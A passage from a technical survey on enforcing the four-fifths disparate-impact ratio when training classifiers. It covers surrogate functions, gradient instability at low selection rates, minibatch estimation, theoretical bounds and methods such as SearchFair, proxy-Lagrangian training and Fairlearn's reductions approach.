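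Multiplying the surrogate by a constant has the opposite effect. Doubling φ doubles b − τa, which leaves the ratio constraint unchanged when its limit is zero, but it halves the gap that a limit on the risk difference allows. A developer adapting code should therefore check the surrogate's height when moving to the ratio and its scale when moving to the difference.

The height is also a problem for Wu and colleagues' hinge pair, in which κ is always at least 0.75 more than 1.25 times δ. The left side is therefore at least 0.75 for any classifier that gives the two groups identical scores, and setting c = 0 would rule out all such classifiers. The limit c has to be higher, and choosing it is difficult. For the risk difference, Bendekgey and Sudderth cite an argument by Lohaus and colleagues that the training problem for some classifiers with hinge constraints in both directions may have no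 solution at any useful limits.

### When a selection rate is close to zero

A developer might prefer to put the ratio itself into the loss, usually as a logarithm, so that halving and doubling it count equally. The gradient, written ∇, is then

$$\nabla \log\frac{a}{b} = \frac{\nabla a}{a} - \frac{\nabla b}{b}$$

Each rate's gradient is divided by the rate. The employer selects 18% of the protected group, so that group's gradient is multiplied by 1/0.18, or about 5.6. At a selection rate of 2% the factor is 50, and at 0.1% it is 1,000. As the rate approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, and one step can move the parameters much too far.

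How serious this is depends on the surrogate. If every protected applicant has a score of −0.499, the ramp gives a rate of 0.001 but still has a slope of 1, so dividing by the rate makes the gradient 1,000 times as large. If every score is below −0.5, the ramp's rate and gradient are both zero, and the division gives 0/0. The sigmoid is safer because its slope is never greater than its value, so when the whole group's rate and gradient are computed from the same records, the division can't produce a gradient larger than the largest gradient of any individual score.

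The form b − τa avoids the division altogether, and near the limit it points training in the same direction. Rearranging the gradient of the risk ratio's logarithm gives

$$\nabla \log\frac{b}{a} = \frac{1}{b}\left(\nabla b - \frac{b}{a}\nabla a\right)$$

When b/a equals τ, the expression in brackets is the gradient of b − τa. The two gradients then differ only by the factor 1/b, which causes problems at low rates.

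If the ratio has to stay in the formula, a developer can cap its slope. Thomdapu, Harshvardhan and Rajawat (2020), in *Stochastic Compositional Gradient Descent under Compositional Csonstraints*, do this for fractions whose denominators are the groups' shares of the population. Applied to b/a, their method would keep the ordinary fraction while a is above some small number ε, and below that would use

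$$\frac{b}{\varepsilon}\left(2 - \frac{a}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

With b at 30% and ε at 5%, both formulas give a ratio of 6 when a equals ε. When a falls to 1%, the true ratio is 30 but the replacement is 10.8, and the replacement rises only to 12 when a reaches zero. These replacement values are still far above any sensible limit, so the classifier remains in violation. The replacement's slope with respect to a stays at −120, while the true ratio's slope would be −3,000 at 1%.

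### Small batches

With large datasets, each training step usually uses a small random batch of records. An ordinary loss is an average over people, so its average over a random batch is an unbiased estimate of its average over the full dataset. The risk ratio is a ratio of two averages, and its value on a random batch is generally a biased estimate. For example, if two batches with the same group sizes both have a non-protected rate of 30%, but protected rates of 10% and 26%, their risk ratios average 2.08, while the ratio for the two batches combined is 1.67. Training on batch ratios would therefore correct for a larger disparity than the one that exists.

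The risk ratio is undefined for any batch in which the classifier accepts no members of the protected group. If 10% of the records are from that group, a batch of 32 contains none of its members about 3% of the time. If the classifier accepts 18% of the group, about 56% of batches contain no accepted members of the group. A sigmoid keeps the denominator above zero when the batch includes protected members, but the ratio still varies widely from batch to batch.

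The form b − τa is again easier to handle. Bendekgey and Sudderth avoid calculating rates within a batch by using weights based on the whole dataset, as the single average over all applicants does. They apply this method to differences in rates, but it also works for b − τa. In the running example, each non-protected acceptance has a weight of 1.5 and each protected acceptance a weight of −3.75. The sum of these weights over a batch, divided by 32, is an unbiased estimate of b − τa, and it can be computed even when the batch has no protected members.

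The estimate is still noisy. The true excess is 0.075, but estimates from batches of 32 have a standard deviation of 0.20, and more than a third of batches would show no violation. Over many steps this noise averages out, as long as the constraint enters the loss directly. If the developer squares the excess in each batch, a common way to penalise violations, the noise no longer averages out. The squared estimate averages about 0.046, while the square of the true excess is less than 0.006, so most of the penalty comes from noise. Training can reduce that noise by accepting fewer people from both groups.

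Drawing a fixed number of people from each group also rules out empty groups. Khatti and colleagues prove that this sampling gives an unbiased gradient for the difference between two surrogate rates, and the same reasoning applies to b − τa. With 16 people from each group, the standard deviation in the example falls to 0.17. Half of the batch then comes from the protected group instead of a third, so the ordinary loss must be reweighted or computed on a separate batch.

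Thomdapu and colleagues deal with the more general problem of optimising a function of averages, such as a ratio or a square. The gradient of such a function depends on the averages themselves, and one batch gives only a poor estimate of them. Their algorithm keeps a running average, w, and updates it with each batch's value, g:

$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \beta_t)\,w_t + \beta_t\,g_t$$

Here t is the step number, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest batch. The algorithm computes the slopes of the averages from the current batch, and uses the running averages wherever the formula needs the values of the averages.

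The training procedure can track the protected selection rate with two running averages, one of the share of all applicants who are both protected and accepted, and one of the share who are protected. In the example these are 0.06 and 0.333, and dividing the first by the second gives 18%. Suppose β is 0.05 and the next batch of 32 includes 10 protected applicants, 4 of them accepted. The rate in the batch is 40%, but the tracked rate rises only to 19%. If a batch has no protected applicants, both averages shrink by 5% and the tracked rate doesn't change.

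The running averages include decisions by earlier versions of the model, so the model must change slowly enough for them to stay accurate. Thomdapu and colleagues therefore shrink the parameter steps faster than β. After T steps, the excess loss and the constraint violation are both at most proportional to $T^{-1/4}$, so halving this bound takes 16 times as many steps. Training with a slightly stricter limit can reduce the expected violation to zero.

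These results require a convex problem, so they can cover b − τa with Wu and colleagues' pairs of functions, but not b/a in general. The experiments on classification used the risk difference. When the groups' shares are known in advance, b − τa doesn't need running averages because it is a weighted average over people. Running averages are more useful when records arrive in a stream and the shares are unknown, or when the developer wants to penalise the ratio or the squared excess.

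*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that there is still no standard method for training deep networks under constraints, and provides a toolbox for comparing four algorithms. Another approach, used in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026), is to enforce the constraint within every batch by adding a final layer that replaces the network's outputs with the closest set that meets the constraint. The layer has usable gradients, so the rest of the network can learn with it in place.

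Meeting a limit in every batch does not guarantee meeting it overall. Suppose one batch has 50 people from each group and the classifier accepts 10% of both. Another has 10 protected and 90 non-protected people, and the classifier accepts 50% of both. The risk ratio is 1 in each batch, but overall the classifier accepts 10 of 60 protected people and 50 of 140 non-protected people, a ratio of 2.14. Troxell and colleagues prove that if every batch has the same proportion of each group, a limit on the difference in rates that is met in every batch is also met overall. The same is true of a limit on b − τa, because each batch then has the same weight in both groups' overall rates.

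A separate limit for every small batch is stricter than necessary, because a disparity in one batch could offset the opposite disparity in another. For small batches of new cases, Troxell and colleagues therefore let individual batches exceed the limit and adjust a penalty according to the violations so far. They trained with larger batches. In tests on 32 synthetic datasets, the layer's median improvement in test loss over the other methods was about 20% with training batches of 256 records and 8% with batches of 2,000. The layer limits differences between groups' average outputs, not between their selection rates, so it shares the linear surrogate's weakness when the aim is to control the ratio of those rates.

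## How far can a relaxed constraint miss the true ratio?

With the linear surrogate, the error is unbounded. Wu and colleagues illustrate this for the risk difference by drawing two classifiers. In the first, both groups have the same mean score, so the surrogate difference is 0, but the true risk difference is 0.25. In the second, the surrogate difference is 0.5 but the true difference is 0, so the constraint would rule out a classifier that accepts both groups equally often.

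The ratio can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that ten people from each group apply to an employer:

| | Scores | Mean score | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-protected group | five at 1, five at −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Protected group | one at 9, nine at −1 | 0 | 10% |

The linear version of b − τa is 0 − 1.25 × 0 = 0, so the classifier meets the constraint even though its true risk ratio is 5. The score of 9 causes this mismatch. Lowering it to 1 would change no decision, but it would reduce the protected group's mean to −0.8 and raise the left side to 1, violating the constraint. In a group of 500, a single score of 499 among scores of −1 could let a classifier with a risk ratio of 250 meet the constraint.

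An extreme score can also make a fair classifier fail the relaxed constraint. If the employer accepts five people from each group, and every score is 1 or −1 except for one non-protected applicant's score of 11, the true ratio is 1, as fairness requires, but the extreme score raises the left side of the constraint to 1.

### Wu and colleagues' guarantee

Wu and colleagues prove a theorem that limits this kind of error for the risk difference. It applies to convex surrogates such as the hinge, and measures both the true difference, RD, and the surrogate difference, RD<sub>κ</sub>, from the lowest values that any scoring function could reach on the data (marked with a minus sign):

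$$\psi\big(RD(h) - RD^-\big) \le RD_\kappa(h) - RD_\kappa^-$$

The function ψ depends on the surrogate. For the hinge, ψ(μ) = μ, so the true difference can't be further above its minimum than the surrogate difference is above its own. For example, if the minimum is −0.5 for the true difference and 0 for the surrogate difference, a surrogate difference of 0.6 guarantees a true difference of at most 0.1. A concave surrogate gives a matching lower bound. To keep the true difference between −d and d, a developer can use the two bounds to calculate limits for the surrogates.

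With the hinge pair, however, these limits are useless. Let D be the largest risk difference that any classifier could have on the data. After substituting the minimums and maximums, the two constraints become

$$E_+[\kappa(h)] + E_-[\kappa(-h)] \le 2 + d - D$$

$$E_+[\kappa(-h)] + E_-[\kappa(h)] \le 2 + d - D$$

where E₊ and E₋ are averages over the non-protected and protected groups, and κ(t) is max(0, 1 + t). For any score, κ(h) + κ(−h) is at least 2, so the left sides add up to at least 4. The right sides add up to 4 + 2d − 2D, so the constraints can both hold only if d is at least D. But in that case every classifier is already within the limit and nobody needs a constraint. On the Adult and Dutch records, D is far above 0.05, so a limit of 0.05 has no solution on either.

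In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) used the extremes for linear classifiers on a small synthetic dataset and found no solution for limits of up to about 1.13 in both directions, although a difference between two rates can never exceed 1.

In their experiments, Wu and colleagues adjusted the hinge limits by hand instead of using the guaranteed ones. They trained classifiers to predict income on 48,842 records from the Adult dataset and occupation on 60,420 records from the Dutch dataset, then plotted the risk differences against the loss. Their method reached much smaller differences than Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint or a later non-linear version of it. It also had a lower loss than the non-linear version at the same risk difference. This is evidence that hinge constraints work well after tuning, but it doesn't test the theorem.

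Wu and colleagues say that their bounds extend to the risk ratio, and Zhang and colleagues say the same in the earlier version that contains the proofs. Neither paper works out the extension, and the ratio constraint they would have started from contains the misprint.

### A bound that holds for the ratio

There is a simpler way to guarantee the ratio. Replace b with something that is never lower and a with something that is never higher:

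$$b \le \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i \in s^+}\max(0,\,1+h(x_i)), \qquad a \ge \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i \in s^-}\min(1,\,h(x_i))$$

If training keeps the first average at or below τ times the second, then b ≤ τa on the training records. This constraint is Wu and colleagues' hinge pair with a limit of zero, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the largest or smallest possible difference.

However, the constraint rejects far too many classifiers. At τ = 1.25, it rejects every classifier whose scores have the same distribution in both groups, even though the selection rates are equal, because for such classifiers the left side is at least 0.75. For example, if 95% of each group score 1 and the rest score −1, the left side is 1.90 − 1.125 = 0.775.

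Some classifiers do pass, but only if their scores follow a strange pattern. With selection rates of 25% and 30%, the accepted non-protected applicants must score barely above the threshold of zero, and the refused protected applicants barely below it. Most of the other applicants must score at least about a point away from it. An ordinary loss function doesn't favor this pattern.

A gentler slope can help. The function max(0, 1 + 0.1h) still bounds the indicator from above, and it averages 1.09 for the groups in which 95% of members score 1. The left side of the constraint is then 1.09 − 1.125 = −0.035, so the classifier passes.

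This only works at high selection rates, whatever the slopes. Suppose both groups have the same scores, with a mean above zero. The average of a convex function is at least its value at the mean, and an upper bound on the indicator is at least 1 at any positive score, so the convex upper bound averages at least 1. The lower bound averages at most the selection rate. The classifier can therefore pass only if 1.25 times the selection rate is at least 1, which means accepting at least 80% of both groups. (If the mean is zero or below, the concave lower bound averages zero or less, and the constraint fails if the classifier accepts anyone.) A classifier that accepts 80% of the protected group already meets the four-fifths threshold, so for groups with similar scores the gentler slope helps only where the constraint is unnecessary.

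A developer can solve the problem by giving up convexity, capping the upper bound at 1 and keeping the lower bound from falling below 0. Suppose a classifier accepts 30% of each group, and in each group 2% score less than a point above the threshold and another 2% less than a point below it. The upper bound is then at most 0.32 and the lower bound at least 0.28. Since 0.32 is less than 1.25 × 0.28 = 0.35, the classifier passes. The guarantee still holds, but flat stretches and local optima make training harder.

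Convex bounds are even stricter for the risk difference. In Bendekgey and Sudderth's log-sigmoid constraint, the averages for non-protected acceptances and protected refusals must sum to at most 1 plus the allowed difference. When the groups have the same scores, the sum is at least 2, so such a classifier would fail any useful limit. They avoid this problem by using the bound only as a penalty in the loss. They measure the true difference after each round of training and raise the penalty's weight, λ, until the difference is small enough.

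### Searching by the true rates

Lohaus and colleagues also use the surrogate only to guide training and judge the result by the true rates. Their method, SearchFair, minimises the loss plus λ times a convex surrogate for the signed risk difference, plus a penalty on complex models. The model usually favours one group when λ is 0 and the other when λ is 1. They prove that under fairly mild conditions the true risk difference changes continuously with λ, so it is zero at some value between them. SearchFair looks for that value by repeatedly halving the interval, and ten halvings narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

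Lohaus and colleagues tested SearchFair on six datasets, ten times each, with linear models and with a more flexible kernel model. The difference on test data was always close to zero, and only a non-convex method by Cotter and colleagues matched it. The linear surrogate did much worse with flexible models. On the Dutch data, it gave small differences with a linear model but not with the kernel model. On 1,000 Adult records, tightening the linear constraint had no effect unless a strong penalty kept the model simple. Lohaus and colleagues explain that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by changing the scores of a few people, such as the applicant with a score of 9 in the example above.

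These tests measured differences, but the search should also work for the ratio, because b − τa changes continuously if both rates do. As before, the two ends of the interval must give values with opposite signs. On Adult, SearchFair and the other fair methods got a difference near zero by nearly always predicting a low income. If such a model gave the favourable prediction to 0.2% of women and 0.6% of men, the difference would be only 0.4 percentage points, but the ratio would be 3. Because b − 1.25a would be only 0.0035, a search for the ratio must use the sign of this value, not how close it is to zero.

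Lohaus and colleagues also show that the covariance constraint does not depend on the threshold. Adding the same number to every score, which is equivalent to moving the cut-off, leaves the covariance unchanged but can change the ratio a great deal. Suppose that scores in the running example are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups. The group means are then about 0.39 standard deviations apart, given the acceptance rates of 18% and 30%. A stricter cut-off that accepts 5% of non-protected applicants would accept 2.1% of protected ones, a risk ratio of 2.4. A lenient one that accepts 80% of non-protected applicants would accept 67% of protected ones, a ratio of 1.19.

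Bendekgey and Sudderth object that the two starting points SearchFair needs may not exist, because the model can degenerate as λ rises before the true difference changes sign. The proof of continuity also doesn't apply to neural networks. In their synthetic example with one outlier, the linear surrogate reached a true difference of 0.03, the same as without the outlier, but the model had become little better than chance. A fairness check alone would not have revealed this loss of accuracy.

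Bendekgey and Sudderth also measured differences in their tests on neural networks. They trained one network from scratch to recognise smiles in celebrity photographs, with sex as the protected attribute. With the linear surrogate, the network degenerated almost immediately, and its log-likelihood, a measure of how well its predicted probabilities fit the labels, was about 1,000 times worse than with the other surrogates. The problem was less severe for networks that started from pre-trained models. They suspect that a network trained from scratch can learn a feature that lowers the surrogate without improving predictions. The log-sigmoid bound can't degenerate, but it gave poorer likelihoods than their other surrogates.

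The linear surrogate is riskier for the ratio than for the difference. In Bendekgey and Sudderth's theorem, a feature can cause degeneration only if its average differs between the groups. But in the linear version of b − 1.25a, adding k to everyone's score lowers the value by 0.25k, even if the groups are identical. The usual logistic regression loss rises by at most k times the share of negative labels. If 74% of the labels are negative, then once λ exceeds about 3, training can lower the total of loss and penalty without limit by raising every score, which produces a classifier that accepts everyone.

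### Extreme scores and near misses

*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, by Wei Yao, Zhanke Zhou and colleagues, measures how common extreme scores are in logistic regression models. They made up 7.6% of the test records in Adult, 5.1% in COMPAS and 0.8% in Bank Marketing, a dataset on who took up a bank's savings offer. Nearly all the extreme scores belonged to positive predictions, so unbounded surrogates overcount acceptances much more than refusals.

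As a remedy, Yao and colleagues propose a sigmoid with adjustable steepness. They compared it with four other surrogates by the absolute risk difference on test data, shown here as a mean and standard deviation:

| Surrogate | Adult (sex) | Bank Marketing (age) | COMPAS (race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.182 ± 0.018 | 0.192 ± 0.003 | 0.281 ± 0.035 |
| Linear | 0.060 ± 0.020 | 0.037 ± 0.041 | 0.039 ± 0.022 |
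| Log-sigmoid | 0.052 ± 0.025 | 0.043 ± 0.038 | 0.039 ± 0.021 |
| Hinge | 0.051 ± 0.025 | 0.035 ± 0.037 | 0.033 ± 0.021 |
| Sigmoid | 0.033 ± 0.011 | 0.021 ± 0.044 | 0.034 ± 0.013 |
| Adjustable sigmoid | 0.029 ± 0.010 | 0.014 ± 0.031 | 0.030 ± 0.018 |

Every surrogate removed most of the original difference, and the adjustable sigmoid left the smallest average difference on all three datasets. Its advantage is clear on Adult but well within the variation between runs on COMPAS. It also benefited because Yao and colleagues chose its steepness by measuring fairness on validation data. On Bank Marketing, where one age group is about 20 times as large as the other, the standard deviations are mostly as large as the averages, so a developer who trains only one model can't rely on getting a typical result.

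The table doesn't give selection rates, so we can't calculate the ratios. If the higher of the two groups' selection rates on Adult were 20%, a difference of 0.060 would mean a disparate-impact ratio of 0.70, and a difference of 0.029 would mean a ratio of 0.86. The choice of surrogate could then determine whether the model met the four-fifths threshold.

A sigmoid limits the influence of extreme scores but miscounts people close to the threshold. In the running example, suppose 60 of the 410 refused protected applicants score just below zero and everyone else is far from it. The sigmoid counts each of these 60 as almost half an acceptance, so the protected group's rate appears to be (90 + 30)/500, or 24%. The constraint holds at τ = 1.25, although the true ratio is 1.67. In the worst case, if every protected applicant scores −0.1 and every non-protected applicant scores 0.1, the sigmoid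 constraint is easily satisfied while the classifier accepts nobody from the protected group and everybody from the other.

Yao and colleagues prove a bound for the case where the sigmoid is within γ of 0 or 1 for everyone. They give the largest possible true difference as half the surrogate limit plus γ. Their proof, however, assumes a surrogate that runs from −1 to 1. For the ordinary sigmoid, a surrogate limit of ε allows a true difference of up to (ε + γ)/(1 − γ). The same reasoning gives a bound for the ratio, if the surrogate constraint holds at τ:

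$$\frac{b}{a} \le \tau \cdot \frac{a + \gamma(1-a)}{a(1-\gamma)}$$

With γ at 0.05 and τ at 1.25, the true ratio can be as high as 1.52 when the protected group's selection rate is 24%, and 4.5 when it is 2%. A steeper sigmoid makes γ smaller. At a steepness of 16, the highest that Yao and colleagues tried, γ is 0.05 if every score is at least 0.18 from the threshold, but the constraint then provides less gradient for training.

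They also try to correct the error during training by multiplying one group's surrogate rate by a factor, which they update until the surrogate difference matches the true one. On Adult, this lowered the linear surrogate's average difference from 0.060 to 0.053 but raised the adjustable sigmoid's from 0.029 to 0.037. For the ratio, such a factor would have the same effect as changing τ. In the example with 60 near misses, the factor for the protected group would be 0.75, since 0.75 × 24% is 18%. The corrected constraint would then detect the violation, at least until training changed the scores again.

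Two papers, one by Lohaus and colleagues and one by Padh and colleagues, tested how well surrogates reproduce a map of the true difference across linear classifiers with varying slopes and intercepts on synthetic data. Lohaus and colleagues found that neither the linear surrogate nor the hinge bounds reproduced the map well. Padh and colleagues' hyperbolic tangent surrogate came closer than the linear surrogate or Zafar and colleagues' non-linear one. Both papers compared differences, and two classifiers with the same difference can have very different ratios.

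*Do we Reach Desired Disparate Impact with In-Processing Fairness Techniques?* (Radovanović, Delibašić and Suknović, 2022) comes closer to testing the ratio itself, by studying whether methods that promote fairness during training reach a chosen level of disparate impact. According to Yao and colleagues, the results on Adult and COMPAS were often disappointing, because training with a fairness constraint or penalty could still produce unfair classifiers.

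### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods still rely on surrogates. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) penalises differences between groups' mean scores because they are easy to work with. It warns that equal means do not imply equal selection rates, and that lowering the penalty may not reduce the true difference in those rates. The warning applies equally to the ratio. Khatti and colleagues use a smoothed step function, with a version for the four-fifths threshold, but they prove a bound on the surrogate's error for demographic parity measured as a difference.

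*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) points out that when the target ratio is exactly 1, the ratio and the difference lead to the same training objective. With τ = 1, b − τa becomes b − a, so a surrogate's height no longer matters. A developer who aims for equal rates can therefore use the evidence on differences to choose a training method. The remaining disparity still has to be measured as a ratio when selection rates are low, because even a tiny difference can then violate the limit.

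## Which training methods hold a classifier to the true ratio?

The most dependable methods count the classifier's actual decisions during training and use a surrogate only to choose the next adjustment. A surrogate steep enough to imitate the count can also work. Both approaches can bring the ratio very close to its limit on the training records, but neither guarantees the same ratio for new applicants. Several of these methods produce a randomised classifier, which makes some decisions about people at random.

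### Ramp rates and repeated solving

In 2016, Goh and colleagues proposed replacing each selection rate with an average of ramp functions, so that a score between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a fraction of an acceptance. Because the ramp isn't convex, they solved a series of convex problems.

The method starts from a classifier that meets the constraint. For each non-protected applicant, it replaces the ramp with a convex function that never falls below it. This function is the hinge max(0, 0.5 + t) if the applicant's current score is 0.5 or less, and the constant 1 if the score is higher. The chosen function equals the ramp at the current score. Protected applicants enter the constraint through their refusals, so the method reverses the sign of their scores before applying the same rule. It then finds the best classifier under these upper bounds and repeats the procedure from the new scores.

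Suppose a non-protected applicant scores 0.2, which both the ramp and the hinge count as 0.7 of an acceptance. If the next classifier raises the score to 3, the hinge counts it as 3.5 acceptances, which overstates the violation. In the following round, the constant replaces the hinge and the count falls to 1.

An ordinary hinge constraint rejects nearly every useful classifier at the four-fifths limit because its overestimate persists throughout training. Here the bound is exact at the start of each round, so training can always keep the current classifier, and no round can break the ramp constraint or increase the loss. The final classifier depends on the starting point and may not be the best one. Goh and colleagues start with every parameter at zero, which gives everyone a score of 0 and both groups a ramp rate of 50%.

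They tested the method on the Adult census records, with 32,561 people for training and 16,281 for testing. The classifier predicted who earned over $50,000, and its rate of positive predictions for men could be at most the rate for women divided by κ. For comparison, they trained the same type of linear classifier under the covariance constraint. Averaged over 100 runs, their method was more accurate on the test data at any given ratio. It also reached ratios that the covariance constraint could not reach at any setting. A later paper with two of the same researchers reports an accuracy gain of up to 0.5%.

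Few later experiments test the ratio of selection rates so directly. However, the method works only for linear classifiers and, according to the later paper, is slow and hard to use with more than a few constraints.

### A ramp value as a probability

A ramp value of 0.7 can be treated as a rough stand-in for an acceptance or as the actual probability of one. If it is a probability, the classifier has a 70% chance of accepting a person who scores 0.2. The ramp rates are then the expected selection rates, and the constraint holds on the training records on average over the random draws.

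The two readings can lead to very different decisions. Suppose every protected applicant scores −0.26, while 30% of non-protected applicants score above 0.5 and the rest below −0.5. The ramp rates are 24% and 30%, which just meets the four-fifths limit. A randomised classifier would accept about 24% of the protected group, but one that accepts only applicants scoring above zero would accept none.

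Even with random decisions, the constraint controls the ratio of the two expected rates, not the expected ratio. The difference shrinks as the number of applicants grows. If each protected applicant has a 24% chance and the non-protected rate stays at 30%, the ratio of expected rates is 1.25, while the expected ratio is about 1.34 with 50 protected applicants and 1.26 with 500.

Goh and colleagues found that ordinary thresholding usually worked better than random decisions, although the exact result on the training records applies only to the random version. In an experiment on a Google product, they limited how many of an old model's decisions a new model could change. With random decisions, the share of changed decisions matched the target almost exactly on the training records but less well on held-out ones. Thresholding gave lower error rates and, for all but the strictest target, changed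 fewer decisions than allowed.

### Setting the multiplier from the true rates

A neural network needs a method that works with gradient descent. In *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) update the model's parameters using a surrogate for b − τa, but set the Lagrange multiplier from the true value.

The proxy-Lagrangian method alternates between two updates. One changes the parameters to reduce a weighted sum of the loss and a hinge version of the constraint. The other calculates b − τa from the classifier's actual decisions and adjusts the weights, which always add up to 1. If b − τa is positive, weight shifts from the loss to the constraint, and if it is negative, weight shifts back. Suppose the hinge version is 0.8 while b − τa is −0.01. A method that used the hinge for both updates would keep shifting weight to the constraint,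 but the proxy-Lagrangian can return to improving accuracy.

These updates may never settle on one model. Suppose training can produce only two:

| | Protected rate, a | Non-protected rate, b | b − 1.25a | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 18% | 30% | 0.075 | 15% |
| Model B | 24% | 27.5% | −0.025 | 19% |

If training minimises the error rate plus λ(b − 1.25a), it picks A whenever λ is below 0.4 and B whenever λ is above it. A breaks the limit b ≤ 1.25a and B is below it, so λ rises when training picks A and falls when it picks B, and training keeps alternating between the two. Using A for a randomly chosen quarter of applicants and B for the rest gives expected rates of 22.5% and 28.1%, a risk ratio of exactly 1.25 and an error rate of 18%.

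The procedure saves many models during training and then finds the best probability for each by solving a linear program, a type of problem that standard software handles well. Cotter and colleagues prove that a solution with m constraints needs at most m + 1 models, so a one-sided limit on the ratio needs at most two. A two-sided limit also needs at most two, because only constraints at their limit add to the number of models, and both constraints can't be at their limit at once unless the classifier accepts nobody.

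The theory limits the expected violation on the training records:

$$E[b - \tau a] \le \frac{\epsilon}{\bar\lambda_1}$$

Here $\bar\lambda_1$ is the average weight on the loss. ε shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The proof for gradient descent requires a convex loss and convex surrogates. For neural networks, the proof assumes an optimiser that can nearly solve each non-convex problem, which ordinary training can't guarantee.

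The guarantee on accuracy is weaker, particularly for the ratio. It compares the result with the best model that meets the hinge version of the constraint, and at τ = 1.25 hardly any useful model does. Because so few do, the theory also can't rule out a very small $\bar\lambda_1$, which would make the limit on the violation useless. A developer can check this by watching the weights during training.

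### Tests of the proxy-Lagrangian

None of Cotter and colleagues' experiments uses the four-fifths rule. The 2018 paper gives a formula for a different "80% rule", which requires the protected group to receive at least 80% of all positive decisions. With 500 protected and 1,000 non-protected applicants, the protected group's selection rate would have to be at least eight times the non-protected group's. The paper traces this rule to the Housing for Older Persons Act of 1995, not to the employment guidelines.

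The closest experiment limits a ratio on the Adult records, but only among people who really earn over $50,000. In each of four groups (women, men, Black people and white people), the rate of positive predictions had to be at least 0.95 times the rate for all high earners. The models were linear. The test results for the two groups that started below the limit were:

| Training method | Models in the mixture | Error rate | Ratio for women | Ratio for Black people |
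|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 14.2% | 0.895 | 0.816 |
| Hinge for both updates | 3 | 15.5% | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Proxy-Lagrangian | 3 | 14.2% | 0.944 | 0.949 |

The hinge overshot the limit and made the classifier less accurate. The proxy-Lagrangian reached 0.95 for both groups in training and narrowly missed it on the test data. Its error rate was the same as the unconstrained model's.

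A second experiment on Adult shows that this result is fragile. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, applied the same 0.95 limits to a different split of the records. Their mixture of a few models reduced the largest violation on the training data from 0.080 to 0.018, but on the test data it was 0.056, the same as without any constraint. They point out that the training data included only 345 Black people with high incomes.

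In Bank Marketing, one of the longer paper's seven datasets, the constraint applied to selection rates but limited a difference rather than a ratio. The rate for each of five age groups could exceed the overall rate by at most 2 percentage points. The unconstrained model broke this limit by 1.5 points on the test data. The best single model saved during proxy-Lagrangian training met it, with an error rate of 9.3% compared with 9.4% for the unconstrained model. A model trained with the hinge for both updates also met the limit, but it did so by predicting that no customer would take up the offer, and it would also satisfy the constraint b − τa ≤ 0.

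Cotter and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive on whether the proxy-Lagrangian outperforms the hinge. On new data, one method often made fewer errors while the other had smaller constraint violations. They still advise against using the hinge for both updates, because doing so sometimes gave much worse results and is hardly any simpler.

They also warn that training can meet a limit on the ratio of selection rates, such as the four-fifths rule, by raising the rates for everyone. An employer that selects 18% of one group and 30% of another could comply by accepting another 30% of each group, which would raise the rates to 48% and 60% but leave the gap at 12 percentage points. If the number of places is fixed, the developer should also constrain the overall selection rate.

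*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) uses one set of records to adjust the model and another to set the multipliers, to help the constraints hold on new data. A complex model can learn chance patterns in the first set, but the second set affects the model only through the multipliers, one per constraint. The paper's bound on how much more the model violates the constraints on new data therefore depends on the size of the second set and the number of constraints, not on the model's complexity.

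In tests on simulated data, models had to reach a recall of at least 97%, where recall is the share of actual positives that a model finds. Splitting the records consistently brought recall on the test data closer to the target than using all of them for both purposes, but it slightly lowered accuracy. The benefit was largest for the most complex model, a network with 100 hidden units. The same split should help with the ratio, although each set must contain enough protected applicants to measure it.

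### A series of weighted classification problems

Some good learning programs, such as those that build decision trees, don't use gradient descent. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* by Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) describes a different method, which can use almost any program that accepts a weight for each training example. The method turns the constraint into those weights.

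Suppose each wrong decision costs 1 and λ is 0.2. In the running example, the population form of the constraint gives each non-protected acceptance a weight of 1.5 and each protected acceptance a weight of −3.75. Multiplying by λ, accepting a non-protected applicant adds 0.3 to the cost, and accepting a protected one subtracts 0.75. Wrongly refusing a good protected applicant therefore costs 1.75, while wrongly accepting a poor one costs only 0.25. The learning program receives these labels and weights:

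| | Labelled a good recruit | Labelled a poor recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | accept, weight 1.75 | refuse, weight 0.25 |
| Non-protected | accept, weight 0.70 | refuse, weight 1.30 |

The program trains a classifier on the weighted examples and needs no code specific to fairness. The method then computes the true b − τa, raises λ if it is positive or lowers λ if it is negative, and trains again. Once λ passes about 0.27, the weight for poor protected recruits would become negative, so the method changes their label to "accept" and gives them a positive weight. The final classifier picks at random among the classifiers trained in the different rounds.

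The method uses no surrogate for the constraint, but its theory assumes that the learning program can find nearly the best classifier for each set of weights. Programs such as logistic regression may not, because they minimise a smooth loss instead of the weighted number of errors. Cotter and colleagues make this point when they compare the method with their own. They also note that Agarwal and colleagues tried a non-random version, which tests a grid of values for λ and keeps the best classifier. It generally did as well as the random version on test data, although a grid becomes impractical with many constraints.

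The method accepts a limit on the ratio because each decision changes b − τa by a fixed amount. Fairlearn, the software library that implements the method, accepts either a difference bound or a ratio bound for its demographic parity constraint. However, it compares each group with the whole population, so in the running example a bound of 0.8 would allow the protected rate to be as low as 0.73 times the non-protected rate. Enforcing the four-fifths rule there would require a bound of about 0.86.

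Even the right bound applies only to the training records. In the Seldonian developers' tests on student grades, Fairlearn's models often failed to meet a required ratio of 0.8 on new data.

### A steep surrogate with a hard limit

Khatti and colleagues returned to surrogates in May 2025, but used ones that approximate the true count more closely. They define disparate impact by the two-sided limit described earlier, in which each group's selection rate must be at least δ times the other's.

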